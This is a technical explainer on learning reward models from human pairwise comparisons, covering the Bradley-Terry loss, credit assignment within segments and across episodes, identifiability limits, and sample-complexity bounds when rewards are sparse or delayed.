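# Why learning rewards from human preferences is hard when rewards are sparse or delayed

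## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Preference-based reward learning trains a computer program when nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People watch two short clips of the program's behaviour and choose the better one. From many such choices, a neural network learns to assign a number, called the reward, to each moment of behaviour. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers have applied the method to video games, simulated robots and language models. It works less well when important events are rare or happen long after the actions that caused them, because people choose between whole clips without identifying which moments made one better.

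### Reinforcement learning in brief

The learning algorithm belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation (a frame of a video game, the joint angles of a robot) and responds with an action (a button press, a torque on a motor). The action changes the environment, and in ordinary reinforcement learning the environment then supplies a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one run from start to finish, a trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did, and the return is the sum of rewards over the whole episode. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

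Most algorithms multiply a reward by a discount factor, a number slightly below 1, once for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent.

Since rewards may lie far ahead, many algorithms also learn a value function, which predicts the return the agent can expect from a given situation if it keeps following its policy. An action-value function predicts the return if the agent takes a given action first and then follows its policy. The difference between the two is the advantage, which measures how much better that action is than what the policy would do on average. The simplest algorithms estimate the value of a situation as the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. A reward at the end of an episode therefore raises the value of the step just before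 it, then the step before that, and so on over many repetitions.

### Sparse reward, delayed reward and credit

A reward is sparse when it is zero on nearly every step. It is delayed when it arrives long after the actions that earned it. Baking bread has both features if the only reward is the taste of the loaf. The baker spends four hours weighing, kneading, proving and baking, and gets no reward until the first bite. If the baker forgot the salt in the first ten minutes, the bad result comes almost four hours after the mistake, and the baker did everything in between properly. Credit assignment means working out that the bad taste came from the missing salt and not from the oven.

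Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assign credit by closeness in time, which favors the actions just before an outcome. They also object to treating "sparse" and "delayed" rewards as the same thing. A baker who sells bread every day and hears each customer's verdict a week later gets plenty of reward, all of it late. A baker looking for the one oven setting that works learns immediately when he finds it, but almost nothing he tries makes a difference. Delay increases the number of actions that might have caused an outcome, while sparsity leaves little signal to trace back to any action.

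The key-to-door task is a standard test of delay. The agent must pick up a key to open a door later, and the key helps only if the agent also does the right things afterwards. In other tasks, the outcome is already settled but slow to appear, and the agent must learn to ignore everything it did while waiting.

Exploration is a separate problem from credit assignment. An agent has to succeed once, perhaps by luck, before credit for success can be assigned. Pignatelli and colleagues acknowledge that experimenters often rely only on qualitative judgement to tell a failure of exploration from a failure of credit assignment.

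### Acting, comparing and fitting

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave preference-based reward learning the form that later work builds on. They reasoned that a reward for scrambling an egg would have to be a function of the robot's sensors, and that a simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but is not what anyone wanted. Demonstrations help only where people can perform the task, and people cannot demonstrate for a robot whose body is nothing like theirs. Having a person supply every reward is not feasible for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. So people judge less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions, and a network called the reward model supplies the reward for the rest.

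Parts of this method existed before. Akrour and colleagues had asked for preferences between whole trajectories. Wilson and colleagues had compared short trajectories, but they assumed the reward was the distance from an unknown target policy and used only simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues note that in TAMER, a system by Knox and Stone, a person rates the agent while watching it behave.

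Three processes run at the same time:

1. **Acting.** The policy plays the game or moves the robot. For every step the reward model computes a predicted reward, $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, from the observation and the action, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to maximise the sum.
2. **Comparing.** The system cuts segments (short stretches of consecutive observations and actions) out of the resulting trajectories, pairs them up and sends the pairs to a labeller.
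3. **Fitting.** Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that its rewards agree with the labeller's choices so far.

The reward model is updated while the policy is learning from it, so the reward changes during training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had already worked with changing rewards. They also spread the labelling over the run. In the Atari games, the labeller first compares 500 pairs from an untrained policy, and the reward model trains on these before the agent starts learning. This lowers the risk of the policy learning bad behaviour from an untrained reward model. New comparisons then arrive at a falling rate, roughly halved after five million frames, but they continue throughout training because an improving policy keeps reaching situations that no labeller has judged.

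The segments last one to two seconds, which is 25 steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 in the robot tasks. The two segments in a pair almost never begin from the same situation. With very short segments, the labeller spends most of the time working out what is happening. Beyond a certain length, labelling time grows in proportion to segment length, and Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest length at which this was true. Longer segments were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame.

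The labeller can answer that one segment is better, that the two are equal, or that he cannot compare them. The written instructions asked contractors to pick the segment "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw in it. They were to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, so having more lives left or being on a more advanced level did not count in its favour. Answers took three to five seconds on average, a rate of 720 to 1,200 an hour, and each carries little information. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the direct successor to the 2017 paper, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues estimated the yield at a few hundred bits per hour per person.

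Why comparisons and not scores? Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores.

### From choices to rewards

The system stores each answer as two segments, $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, and a label $\mu$. If the labeller prefers one segment, $\mu$ puts all its weight on that segment. If the labeller calls them equal, $\mu$ puts half its weight on each, so the answer still provides evidence about the reward. The system discards pairs that the labeller could not compare.

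To connect the labels with rewards, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. The reward model's rewards are added up within each segment to give a partial return, and the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$ is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

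The predicted probability that a person prefers one segment to another depends only on the difference between their partial returns. It is 50 per cent when the returns are equal, about 73 per cent for a segment whose return is higher by 1, and about 95 per cent for one whose return is higher by 3. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap between two players' ratings to predict the chance that one beats the other.

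Fitting means choosing the reward model that minimises the cross-entropy loss. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$, and $m$ for the weight that the label $\mu$ puts on $\sigma^1$, which is 1, 0 or one half. A single comparison then has the loss

$$\ell = -\,m \log p \,-\, (1-m)\log(1-p),$$

and the total loss is the sum of $\ell$ over all stored comparisons. For a clear preference the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had placed on the labeller's actual choice: 0.31 if that probability was 73 per cent, 1.31 if it was 27 per cent. For an "equal" label the loss is lowest when the two predicted partial returns are the same.

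Under the formula, labellers make mistakes mostly on close comparisons and almost never on obvious ones. Real people also press the wrong key at a roughly constant rate, even when the better option is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random, which replaces $\hat P$ with $0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$. No answer can then have a predicted probability below 5 per cent, so one slip adds at most about 3 to the loss, however large the difference in predicted reward.

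The comparisons also don't fully determine the reward. Adding the same constant to every step's reward has no effect on the formula, because both segments have the same length and the constant cancels. Doubling every reward keeps the segments in the same order and only makes the predicted probabilities more extreme, so the size of the rewards reflects how consistent the labels are more than how important the differences between segments are. Reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of rewards, so Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, repeated the adjustment every 100,000 steps and described it as important for stable training.

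The reward model is a small ensemble, usually of three networks. Each network trains on its own random resample of the comparisons, and the predicted reward is the average of their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show the labeller, the system draws ten times as many candidates as it needs, has each network predict the labeller's answer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions disagree most. Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation to asking the most useful question and found that it hurt performance in some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues found no gain over choosing pairs at random and stopped using it.

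According to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most methods still use the Bradley-Terry model. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *UBP2* (2026) both build their reward models on the same sum of predicted rewards.

Using a sum assumes that a labeller, in effect, adds up the rewards within a segment and does not care when they occur, so a point scored on the first step counts as much as a point on the last. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and added that discounting within the segment, or inferring the labeller's own discounting, would be just as reasonable. Policy training does discount rewards, by a factor of 0.99 per step in the Atari games, so reward learning and policy training weigh time differently. The difference is small over a 25-step segment, where the last step keeps 79 per cent of the weight of the first. Studies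 of labellers examine whether people judge by anything like a sum.

### Two credit problems

Suppose that in the key-to-door task the key is 200 steps from the door, only opening the door has value, and the labeller sees segments of 25 steps. One segment shows the agent walking the last of the corridor and opening the door, and the other shows it wandering. The labeller picks the first segment.

Training must also determine which of the 25 steps earned the preference, a problem we can call credit within a segment. A single label can't do this, because the loss has the same slope with respect to the predicted reward of every step in a segment. If the model gave the preferred segment a probability of 73 per cent, the label pushes the predicted reward of every step in that segment up with the same force, 0.27, and every step in the other segment down with that force. Walking the corridor therefore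 gains as much predicted reward as opening the door. Only further comparisons, in which the agent walks the corridor without opening the door, can correct this. Until they do, the agent can collect predicted reward by walking back and forth in the corridor with the door closed.

Training the policy raises a different problem, assigning credit over the episode, which ordinary reinforcement learning has too. Even with a perfect reward model that rewards only opening the door, the reward comes 200 steps after the agent picks up the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward counts for only 13 per cent of its full value at the step where the agent picks up the key, and the algorithm must still determine that this step, and none of the later ones, made the difference.

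Assigning credit within a segment depends on labels, which number in the hundreds or thousands, while assigning credit over the episode depends on the agent's own experience, which ran to 50 million steps in the Atari experiments. Labellers can shift some of the burden from experience to labels by also preferring segments in which the agent picks up the key. The reward model then learns to reward picking up the key, and the policy no longer has to bridge 200 steps. But the contractors were told to judge what they saw, which discouraged them from favouring actions whose benefit shows only later.

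Exploration comes before both. If the agent has never reached the door, no segment shows it opening. More generally, Ibarz and colleagues noted that when the agent explores little of the environment, the segments look alike and the labeller's comparisons provide little information.

Experimenters can partly separate these causes by comparing two agents. The first trains on the true reward, so it has to assign credit over the episode but not within a segment. The second learns from a synthetic labeller, a program that computes each segment's partial return from the known reward and prefers the segment with the higher return. This agent faces both credit problems but no human error. If it does worse than the first agent, a likely cause is the reward model. If both agents fail, a likely cause is credit assignment over the episode or exploration. The comparison is imperfect because a misplaced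 reward can be useful. For example, a reward model that rewards walking towards the door assigns credit wrongly within the segment, but it also gives the policy an earlier signal to follow.

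## What comparing segments reveals about the reward of each step

A few lines of algebra show how much of a label on a whole segment reaches the individual step.

### The same push for every step

Dividing the top and bottom of the Bradley-Terry formula by the exponential of the first segment's partial return gives

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta)}, \qquad \Delta = \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) - \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t).$$

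The individual rewards affect the prediction, and so the loss, only through Δ, the difference between the two predicted partial returns. Raising one step's reward by 0.2 and lowering another's by 0.2 within the same segment doesn't change the loss.

With $p$ (the predicted probability) and $m$ (the label's weight on $\sigma^1$) as before, the slope of the loss $\ell$ with respect to Δ is $p - m$. Every reward in $\sigma^1$ enters Δ with a plus sign and every reward in $\sigma^2$ with a minus sign, so by the chain rule

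$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)} = p - m, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)} = m - p \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. When the labeller prefers $\sigma^1$, $m$ is 1, and training pushes each reward in $\sigma^1$ up and each reward in $\sigma^2$ down with equal strength, $1-p$. That strength is 0.73 if the model gave the labeller's choice a 27 per cent chance, and 0.05 if it gave it a 95 per cent chance. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives the same slope for repeated comparisons of one pair, with $m$ replaced by the share of comparisons that the first item wins. The pushes cancel once the predicted probability equals that share.

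The 10 per cent allowance for random answers changes the size of the force, but the force is still the same on every step of a segment. At a predicted probability of 73 per cent, the force is 0.25 instead of 0.27. The change is much larger when the model is confident and the labeller disagrees. If the chosen segment's predicted partial return is 5 lower than the other segment's, the force drops from 0.99 to 0.11. The rewards then barely change in response to an accidental label, or to a correct label that contradicts a confident but mistaken reward model.

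In practice a network produces the rewards, and training adjusts its weights rather than the rewards directly. Each weight changes in proportion to the gradient that the step rewards share, multiplied by the weight's combined effect on all the steps. So only two things can separate the rewards of steps within one segment: the same kinds of step may appear in other comparisons with different outcomes, and the network tends to give similar rewards to steps that look alike.

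### Three rewards that fit the same choices

A small version of the key-to-door task makes the ambiguity concrete. Segment A is *walk, take key, walk, open door*. Segment B is *walk, walk, wait, wait*. The true reward is 1 for opening the door and 0 for everything else. Suppose that a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model compares A with B many times and chooses A 73 per cent of the time, as the model predicts for a true difference of 1. Each segment contains two walking steps, which cancel, so

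$$\Delta = \text{key} + \text{door} - 2 \times \text{wait}.$$

Any rewards that make this expression equal to 1 fit the labels perfectly. Here are three of them, with all the other rewards at zero:

| Reward model | Partial return of A | Partial return of B | Predicted chance of A | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key = 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | Take the key, and take it again if it can be put down |
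| door = 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | Fetch the key and open the door |
| wait = −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 73% | Keep moving; walking in circles is as good as opening the door |

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same point with five-step segments that have the same total but very different values at individual steps. Its model predicts advantages instead of rewards, but it also sums them over the segment, so the ambiguity is the same.

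Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the model. If the model is a table with one reward for each kind of step, all starting at zero, each update raises *key* and *door* by the same amount, lowers *wait* by twice as much and leaves *walk* unchanged. Training stops with *key* and *door* at 1/6 and *wait* at −1/3, which matches none of the three rows above and rewards taking the key as much as opening the door. With a network, the result also depends on the initial weights and on what the steps look like. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the selection as arbitrary when labels are few. The learned reward function gets the segments' returns right but the rewards within them wrong, and it fails on behaviour outside the labelled data.

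A third segment, C, narrows the choice. It is *take key, walk, wait, wait*, so its total reward differs from B's by *key − walk*. A labeller who adds up rewards gets zero for both segments and calls them equal, so taking the key must be worth the same as walking. That rules out the row with key = 1 and leaves the other two. The total for a segment of four walking steps differs from B's by 2 × (*walk − wait*). The labeller calls this pair equal too, so waiting must be worth the same as walking. The only remaining possibility is that opening the door is worth 1 more than any other step.

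Three comparisons, two of them ties, were enough to determine the rewards of four kinds of step, up to a constant added to every reward. In general, $n$ kinds of step need $n-1$ comparisons, none of which repeats information in the others, and the comparisons never determine that constant.

However, the tie between C and B removes any reward for taking the key, so the policy faces the long delay again. Taranovic and colleagues, following Knox and colleagues, model preferences with advantages because they expect people to judge how good the actions were, not just the rewards collected. A labeller who judged that way might well prefer C.

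### What rare rewards cost

Every comparison in the example included a segment chosen for what the comparison would reveal. Random pairs are less useful, and become even less so as rewards become rarer. Suppose a share $q$ of all segments contains one rewarded event and the rest contain none. A comparison is informative, meaning the two partial returns differ, only when exactly one of its segments contains the event. For a random pair, this happens with probability $2q(1-q)$.

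Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. With random pairs, these budgets would contain the following numbers of informative comparisons:

| Share of segments with the event | Informative pairs | Out of 700 labels | Out of 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 350 | 2,750 |
| 10% | 18% | 126 | 990 |
| 1% | 2% | 14 | 109 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 or 2 | 11 |

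Each network in the ensemble trains on only about nine of the fourteen informative labels, because Christiano and colleagues hold back about 37 per cent of the comparisons from each network for validation. Each answer also carries less information when the event is rare. If the labeller can answer "first", "second" or "equal", an answer carries at most 1.5 bits when half the segments contain the event, and at most 0.16 bits when 1 per cent do.

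The formula is symmetric, so an agent that succeeds in 99 per cent of segments produces as few informative pairs as one that succeeds in 1 per cent. Low success is worse because it comes early, when the reward model has no previous labels to rely on.

Longer segments make a larger share of pairs informative. If a rewarded event happens on average once in 1,000 steps, about 0.2 per cent of random pairs are informative when segments are single steps, about 5 per cent when they have 25 steps and about 17 per cent when they have 100. But each informative label then spreads its effect on the learned reward over more steps. In a 100-step segment, the learned reward rises for 99 uninvolved steps along with the one that mattered, and it takes more comparisons to bring it back down for those 99.

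Ties lower the reward of steps that gained it because they came before a rewarded event. For an "equal" label, $m$ is one half, and the slope $p - \tfrac12$ pulls the two partial returns together. A corridor step that gained reward because it came before the open door loses that reward when it appears in a tie against aimless wandering. The steps that make up most of the agent's experience settle at a common level, and the rewarded event stands out against it. An "equal" label is also less noisy than a forced choice. A Bradley-Terry labeller who has to choose between two equal segments chooses at random, and each choice pushes the reward of every step up or down with a slope of magnitude about one half. Only the average over many such choices matches the effect of a single "equal" label.

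In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, the synthetic labeller often produced ties because both segments had zero reward. They wrote that ties provide significant information "as long as they are not too common", and that ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared segments rather than single states.

When ties are too common, a reward model can miss the event and still have close to the lowest possible loss. A model that gives every step the same reward predicts 50 per cent for every pair, so its average loss is 0.693, which is also the lowest possible loss on a tie. If 2 per cent of the pairs are informative, a model that has learnt the event perfectly can save almost all of the loss on those pairs, but this lowers the average by only 2 per cent, from 0.693 to about 0.68. Any penalty on the network's weights that outweighs this small gain keeps the reward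 flat.

### What no number of comparisons can settle

Even unlimited labels would leave some ambiguity about the reward. In the simplest case, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. The constant can still change the agent's behavior, depending on how episodes end. Suppose that opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and that the reward model adds 0.1 to every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, opening the door immediately gives a return of 1.1, while staying in the room forever gives a return of 10, so the agent never opens the door. A negative constant can instead make the agent end the episode as soon as possible, even by falling into a pit.

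Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because the end of an episode gives away information about the task. In the robot tasks, falling brought a penalty that the agent had to learn, instead of ending the episode. In the Atari games, the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended. Fixed-length episodes also make the constant added to each step's reward harmless, since every policy collects the same total from it.

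Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable after infinitely many labels. They consider this ambiguity harmless if all the remaining reward functions give the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policy.

Skalse and colleagues' strongest positive result concerns a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model and compares segments of any length. The labels then determine the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment, including any constant added to all rewards. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is zero. The log-odds that the labeller prefers the step equal the step's reward times a factor β, which measures how consistent the labeller is. But a person cannot be asked to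 compare a video with no video, and comparisons between segments of equal length do not reveal the added constant. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on length as an open question. Such limits can lose more information than this constant. For example, if a light in the environment alternates between red and green at every step, every segment with an even number of steps contains both colours equally often, so comparing such segments cannot distinguish a reward for red from a reward for green. This ambiguity is harmless because the agent cannot control the light.

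Skalse and colleagues also found that a labeller who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the frequency of each answer reveals the gap between the two segments' returns, whereas a perfect labeller reveals only which return is higher. Suppose a coin is worth 0.3 and opening the door 1. Perfect comparisons of single steps show only that the coin is worth something and the door is worth more. Longer segments narrow the range, because three coins lose to the door and four coins beat it, so a coin must be worth between a quarter and a third of the door. The overall scale remains unknown, since doubling every reward changes none of a perfect labeller's answers.

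Knowing only the order of preferences may not be enough when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that knows only that the door beats the coin cannot decide between a certain coin and a 50 per cent chance of opening the door. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues do not count perfect comparisons among the sources that are generally sufficient for finding an optimal policy in a fixed environment.

What can be learned from a labeller's mistakes depends on the exact form of the noise. A labeller who answers at random 10 per cent of the time and otherwise never errs picks the better segment 95 per cent of the time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10, so the size of the gap can't be inferred from how often each segment is chosen. Even under the Bradley-Terry model, the labels determine only the product of β and the reward. In the synthetic experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the labeller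 always chose the segment with the higher return, so the labels did not determine the scale of the rewards. A penalty on the network's weights kept the rewards from growing without limit.

**Placement over an episode.** When the labeller compares only whole episodes from the start, the labels leave open a further change, called potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with the same value for all starting states and zero where the episode ends, and replace the reward $R$ with

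$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ the state after it and $\gamma$ the discount factor. When the discounted rewards of an episode are added up, each Φ cancels against the one from the next step, and only the value at the start remains. Every comparison between episodes comes out as before.

In the key-to-door task, let Φ be 1 while the agent holds the key and the door is closed, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking the key now gives a reward of 0.99, each step of carrying it gives −0.01, opening the door gives 0, and dropping the key gives −1. The reward has moved from the door to the key, and the discounted return of every episode is unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. This reward differs from the row with key = 1 in the table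 because it penalizes dropping the key, while that row rewards the agent again each time it picks the key up.

Potential shaping changes how hard the task is to learn, because the agent gets the shaped reward as soon as it takes the key instead of 200 steps later. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms may not find an optimal policy, so two rewards with the same optimal policies may still produce different agents. Comparisons of whole episodes therefore don't determine where in the episode the reward falls, which sets the length of the delay.

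Comparing a short segment of the agent taking the key with one of it wandering can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, because the key segment has a return of 0 under the original reward and 0.99 under the shaped one. But a labeller who adds up the true rewards will call the comparison a tie. Labels that identify the reward perfectly therefore recover the original sparse reward, including its delay.

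### When more comparisons help

More labels help if they compare things that earlier labels did not. A million further comparisons of A with B would determine *key + door − 2 × wait* precisely, but not the three rewards separately. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well comparisons cover the combinations of rewards that matter with a quantity they call connectivity. For a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of times each kind of step occurs, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the feature differences between compared items, scaled by how much the features vary in the cases where the model will later be used. It is zero when some combination of rewards matters in use but no comparison has tested it. Their upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

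The researchers tested the idea on 16 artificial items with known scores by changing how they drew the losing item in each pair. Connectivity was 3 to 4 when they drew losers roughly uniformly, but fell to 0.03 when almost all losers came from the lowest-scoring items and to 0.006 when almost all came from the highest-scoring items. Low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The model also learnt the same ranking from fewer comparisons when the scores were evenly spaced. The items were single objects, not sequences of steps, so the experiment supports the general principle but doesn't measure how credit is divided among the steps of a segment.

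An agent's policy determines which segments can be compared. Suppose the agent always takes the same three steps through a doorway before opening the door, and never takes them at any other time. Every segment that shows the whole approach then contains three doorway steps and one opening, so labels on these segments can determine only the total reward of the four. More of these segments would not show how the total is divided, but segments that begin or end partway through the approach would help, as would a change in the policy. If the reward model assigns too much reward to the doorway steps, the policy may learn to walk in and out of the doorway without opening the door. New segments then show this behaviour, which the earlier data lacked, and labels on them correct the mistake. Christiano and colleagues normally collected labels throughout training, and obtained poor policies when they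 collected all the labels at the beginning.

Verma and Metcalf attribute the ambiguity to a shortage of labels. They argue that a large enough dataset would produce a reward function that agrees with human preferences everywhere in the environment. Taranovic and colleagues argue that a lack of detailed labels is not the whole explanation, because the model is trained on whole segments but policy optimisation uses it to score single steps. The algebra supports Verma and Metcalf in the limit of many labels, provided that the comparisons are varied enough and the labeller judges each segment by the sum of its rewards. With a few hundred labels, most of them ties if rewards are sparse, the concern of Taranovic and colleagues still applies in practice.

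More data cannot correct a wrong assumption about the labeller. Pukdee and colleagues show that when choices do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, fitting it still converges, but to the closest approximation the model can express. As they increased the training data from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. The learned scores approached their target equally well in both cases.

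Preference-based reward learning also assumes that labellers judge a segment by the sum of its step rewards, which can be false. Suppose the model gives each kind of step the same reward wherever it occurs. The segments *open door, walk, walk, walk* and *walk, walk, walk, open door* then have equal partial returns, so the model predicts that each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, whatever the rewards are. A labeller who cares how a segment ends will always choose the second, and no rewards for walking and opening the door can reproduce that choice.

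## How many comparisons and how much experience the theory requires

Even a labeller who judges by the sum of the rewards provides little evidence about any single action, because the sum also includes the rewards for all the other actions.

### The noise from the other actions

An episode has $H$ steps, and at each step the agent presses a left or a right button at random. At every step one button is worth +1 and the other −1, and the agent doesn't initially know which. It sees only the total at the end of the episode.

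To estimate the worth of the left button at step 1, the agent can reverse the sign of the total in every episode where it pressed right at that step, then average over episodes. Each episode then gives the true worth, +1 or −1, plus the results of the $H-1$ other presses, which are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each of these results has a variance of 1, so together they add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{H-1}$. With 100 steps, the noise in a single episode is about 10 times as large as the worth being estimated.

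Averaging over $n$ episodes divides the noise by $\sqrt n$. With $H$ steps per episode, the signal reaches twice the remaining noise after $4(H-1)$ episodes, or 396 episodes when $H = 100$. Even then, the estimate has the wrong sign for about 2 per cent of the steps. An agent that saw the reward of every step would need only one episode.

Comparisons give the agent less information than totals. Suppose the labeller sees two of these episodes and picks the one with the higher total, or picks at random if the totals are equal. The gap between the totals includes noise from 199 other presses, and the label records only which total is higher. An episode with the better button at step 1 wins 52.8 per cent of its comparisons. To be as certain as before, the agent needs about 630 comparisons, or 1,260 episodes, more than three times as many as with totals.

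In this model, cutting the episodes into 25-step segments does not reduce the number of labels needed. Each quarter of the episode takes about 160 comparisons, or about 640 in total. But the labeller watches only a quarter as much footage, which fits Christiano and colleagues' finding that longer segments were less useful per frame.

The agent can avoid much of the noise because it has a record of the other buttons it pressed. Each episode gives one linear equation in 100 unknown values, so 100 episodes with linearly independent records determine them exactly. Any method needs at least 23 episodes, because the 100 unknown signs amount to 100 bits and each total provides at most about 4.4 bits. A forced choice between two episodes provides at most one bit, so learning the signs from comparisons takes at least 100 of them.

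Sparse rewards make this problem easier. If only one of the 100 steps can earn a reward, about a dozen totals are enough to find it, because each total rules out roughly half of the remaining candidates. Sparse rewards make learning harder when random behaviour seldom produces the reward, which cannot happen in this model.

### Discounting and value functions

Once a reward model supplies a reward for every step, the same noise affects policy training. An action may affect every later reward, so a simple algorithm credits it with all of them. Discounting shrinks the later rewards and their noise. The table shows the noise in the credit for the first of the 100 presses, and the number of episodes needed for the signal to be twice the noise. In the last column, the first press earns its +1 or −1 only after 50 steps.

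| Discount factor | Noise in one episode | Episodes needed, immediate reward | Episodes needed, reward 50 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 9.9 | 396 | 396 |
| 0.99 | 6.5 | 170 | 465 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 17 | 642,000 |

Strong discounting makes immediate effects easy to learn and delayed ones nearly impossible. It also introduces bias, an error that more data doesn't remove. With a factor of 0.9, an action that earns 0.1 now and costs 1 after 50 steps looks like a gain of about 0.095.

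With a value function, the credit for an action becomes its own reward, plus the discounted predicted value of the next state, minus the predicted value of the current one. If the predictions were exact, the noise in the button model would vanish and one episode would be enough. But errors in the predictions carry over to every estimate. In the key-to-door task, a value function that assigns the same value to the corridor with and without the key never gives credit for taking the key. A compromise is to add up the actual rewards of the next ten steps and use the prediction after that. In the button model, this leaves a noise of 3 from the nine other presses, and the estimate still misses later effects that the value function doesn't predict.

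Discounting and value functions need a reward for each step, so they don't help the reward model learn from labels on whole segments. Choosing the segment length involves a similar trade-off, because a short segment contains less noise but cuts off later consequences.

### Learning from one result per episode

Most theorems about this kind of feedback bound the cumulative shortfall, which is the sum over all episodes of how far the expected return of the agent's policy falls below that of the best policy. If the shortfall after $K$ episodes is at most $C\sqrt K$, the average per episode is at most $C/\sqrt K$, so doubling $C$ quadruples the number of episodes needed to guarantee the same average. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithms.

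*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) extends the regression idea to tasks in which actions change the state. A task has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps, and each state-action pair has an unknown average reward between 0 and 1. After an episode, the agent sees the total reward and the pairs it visited. It uses least squares to estimate the average rewards from the totals and the number of visits to each pair. Regression removes the noise from the other actions, but not the randomness of the rewards. In a total of $H$ rewards, this randomness has a standard deviation of up to $\sqrt H/2$, or 5 for 100 steps.

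If the agent already knows how actions change the state, the shortfall is at most $SAH\sqrt K$, but choosing each policy requires solving a type of problem that is generally intractable. Drawing a plausible reward function at random and following the best policy for it is tractable, but multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{SA}$. If the agent must also learn how actions change the state, this method's bound is $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ when $SA \ge H$.

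With a visible reward at every step, the best possible rate is $H\sqrt{SAK}$. For 50 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, the bound for totals is about 14,000 times larger, so by that bound the same average shortfall takes about 200 million times as many episodes. The number of steps accounts for a factor of 100 in the 200 million, in line with the button model, and the states and actions account for the rest. Efroni and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm or a better proof could reduce the gap.

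Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, replace the total with a single bit, success or failure. They assume that the chance of success is a logistic function of a weighted sum of $d$ features of the trajectory. The learner can compute the features but doesn't know the weights. After $N$ episodes the main part of the bound is

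$$\left[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\bigl(d^3 + B^{3/2}\bigr)\right]\sqrt N,$$

where $B$ limits the size of the weights and κ measures how flat the logistic curve becomes. Where success is almost certain or almost impossible, a change in the score hardly changes the success rate, so labels carry little information about the score. κ is at least 4 and can grow exponentially with $B$.

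This bound depends on the number of steps both directly and through the number of features. The example has 20,000 features if each combination of step, state and action gets its own. The bound then improves on the trivial one, which assumes that every episode fails, only after more than $10^{30}$ episodes. With ten well-chosen features, it still takes about a billion episodes, even with κ at its minimum and small weights.

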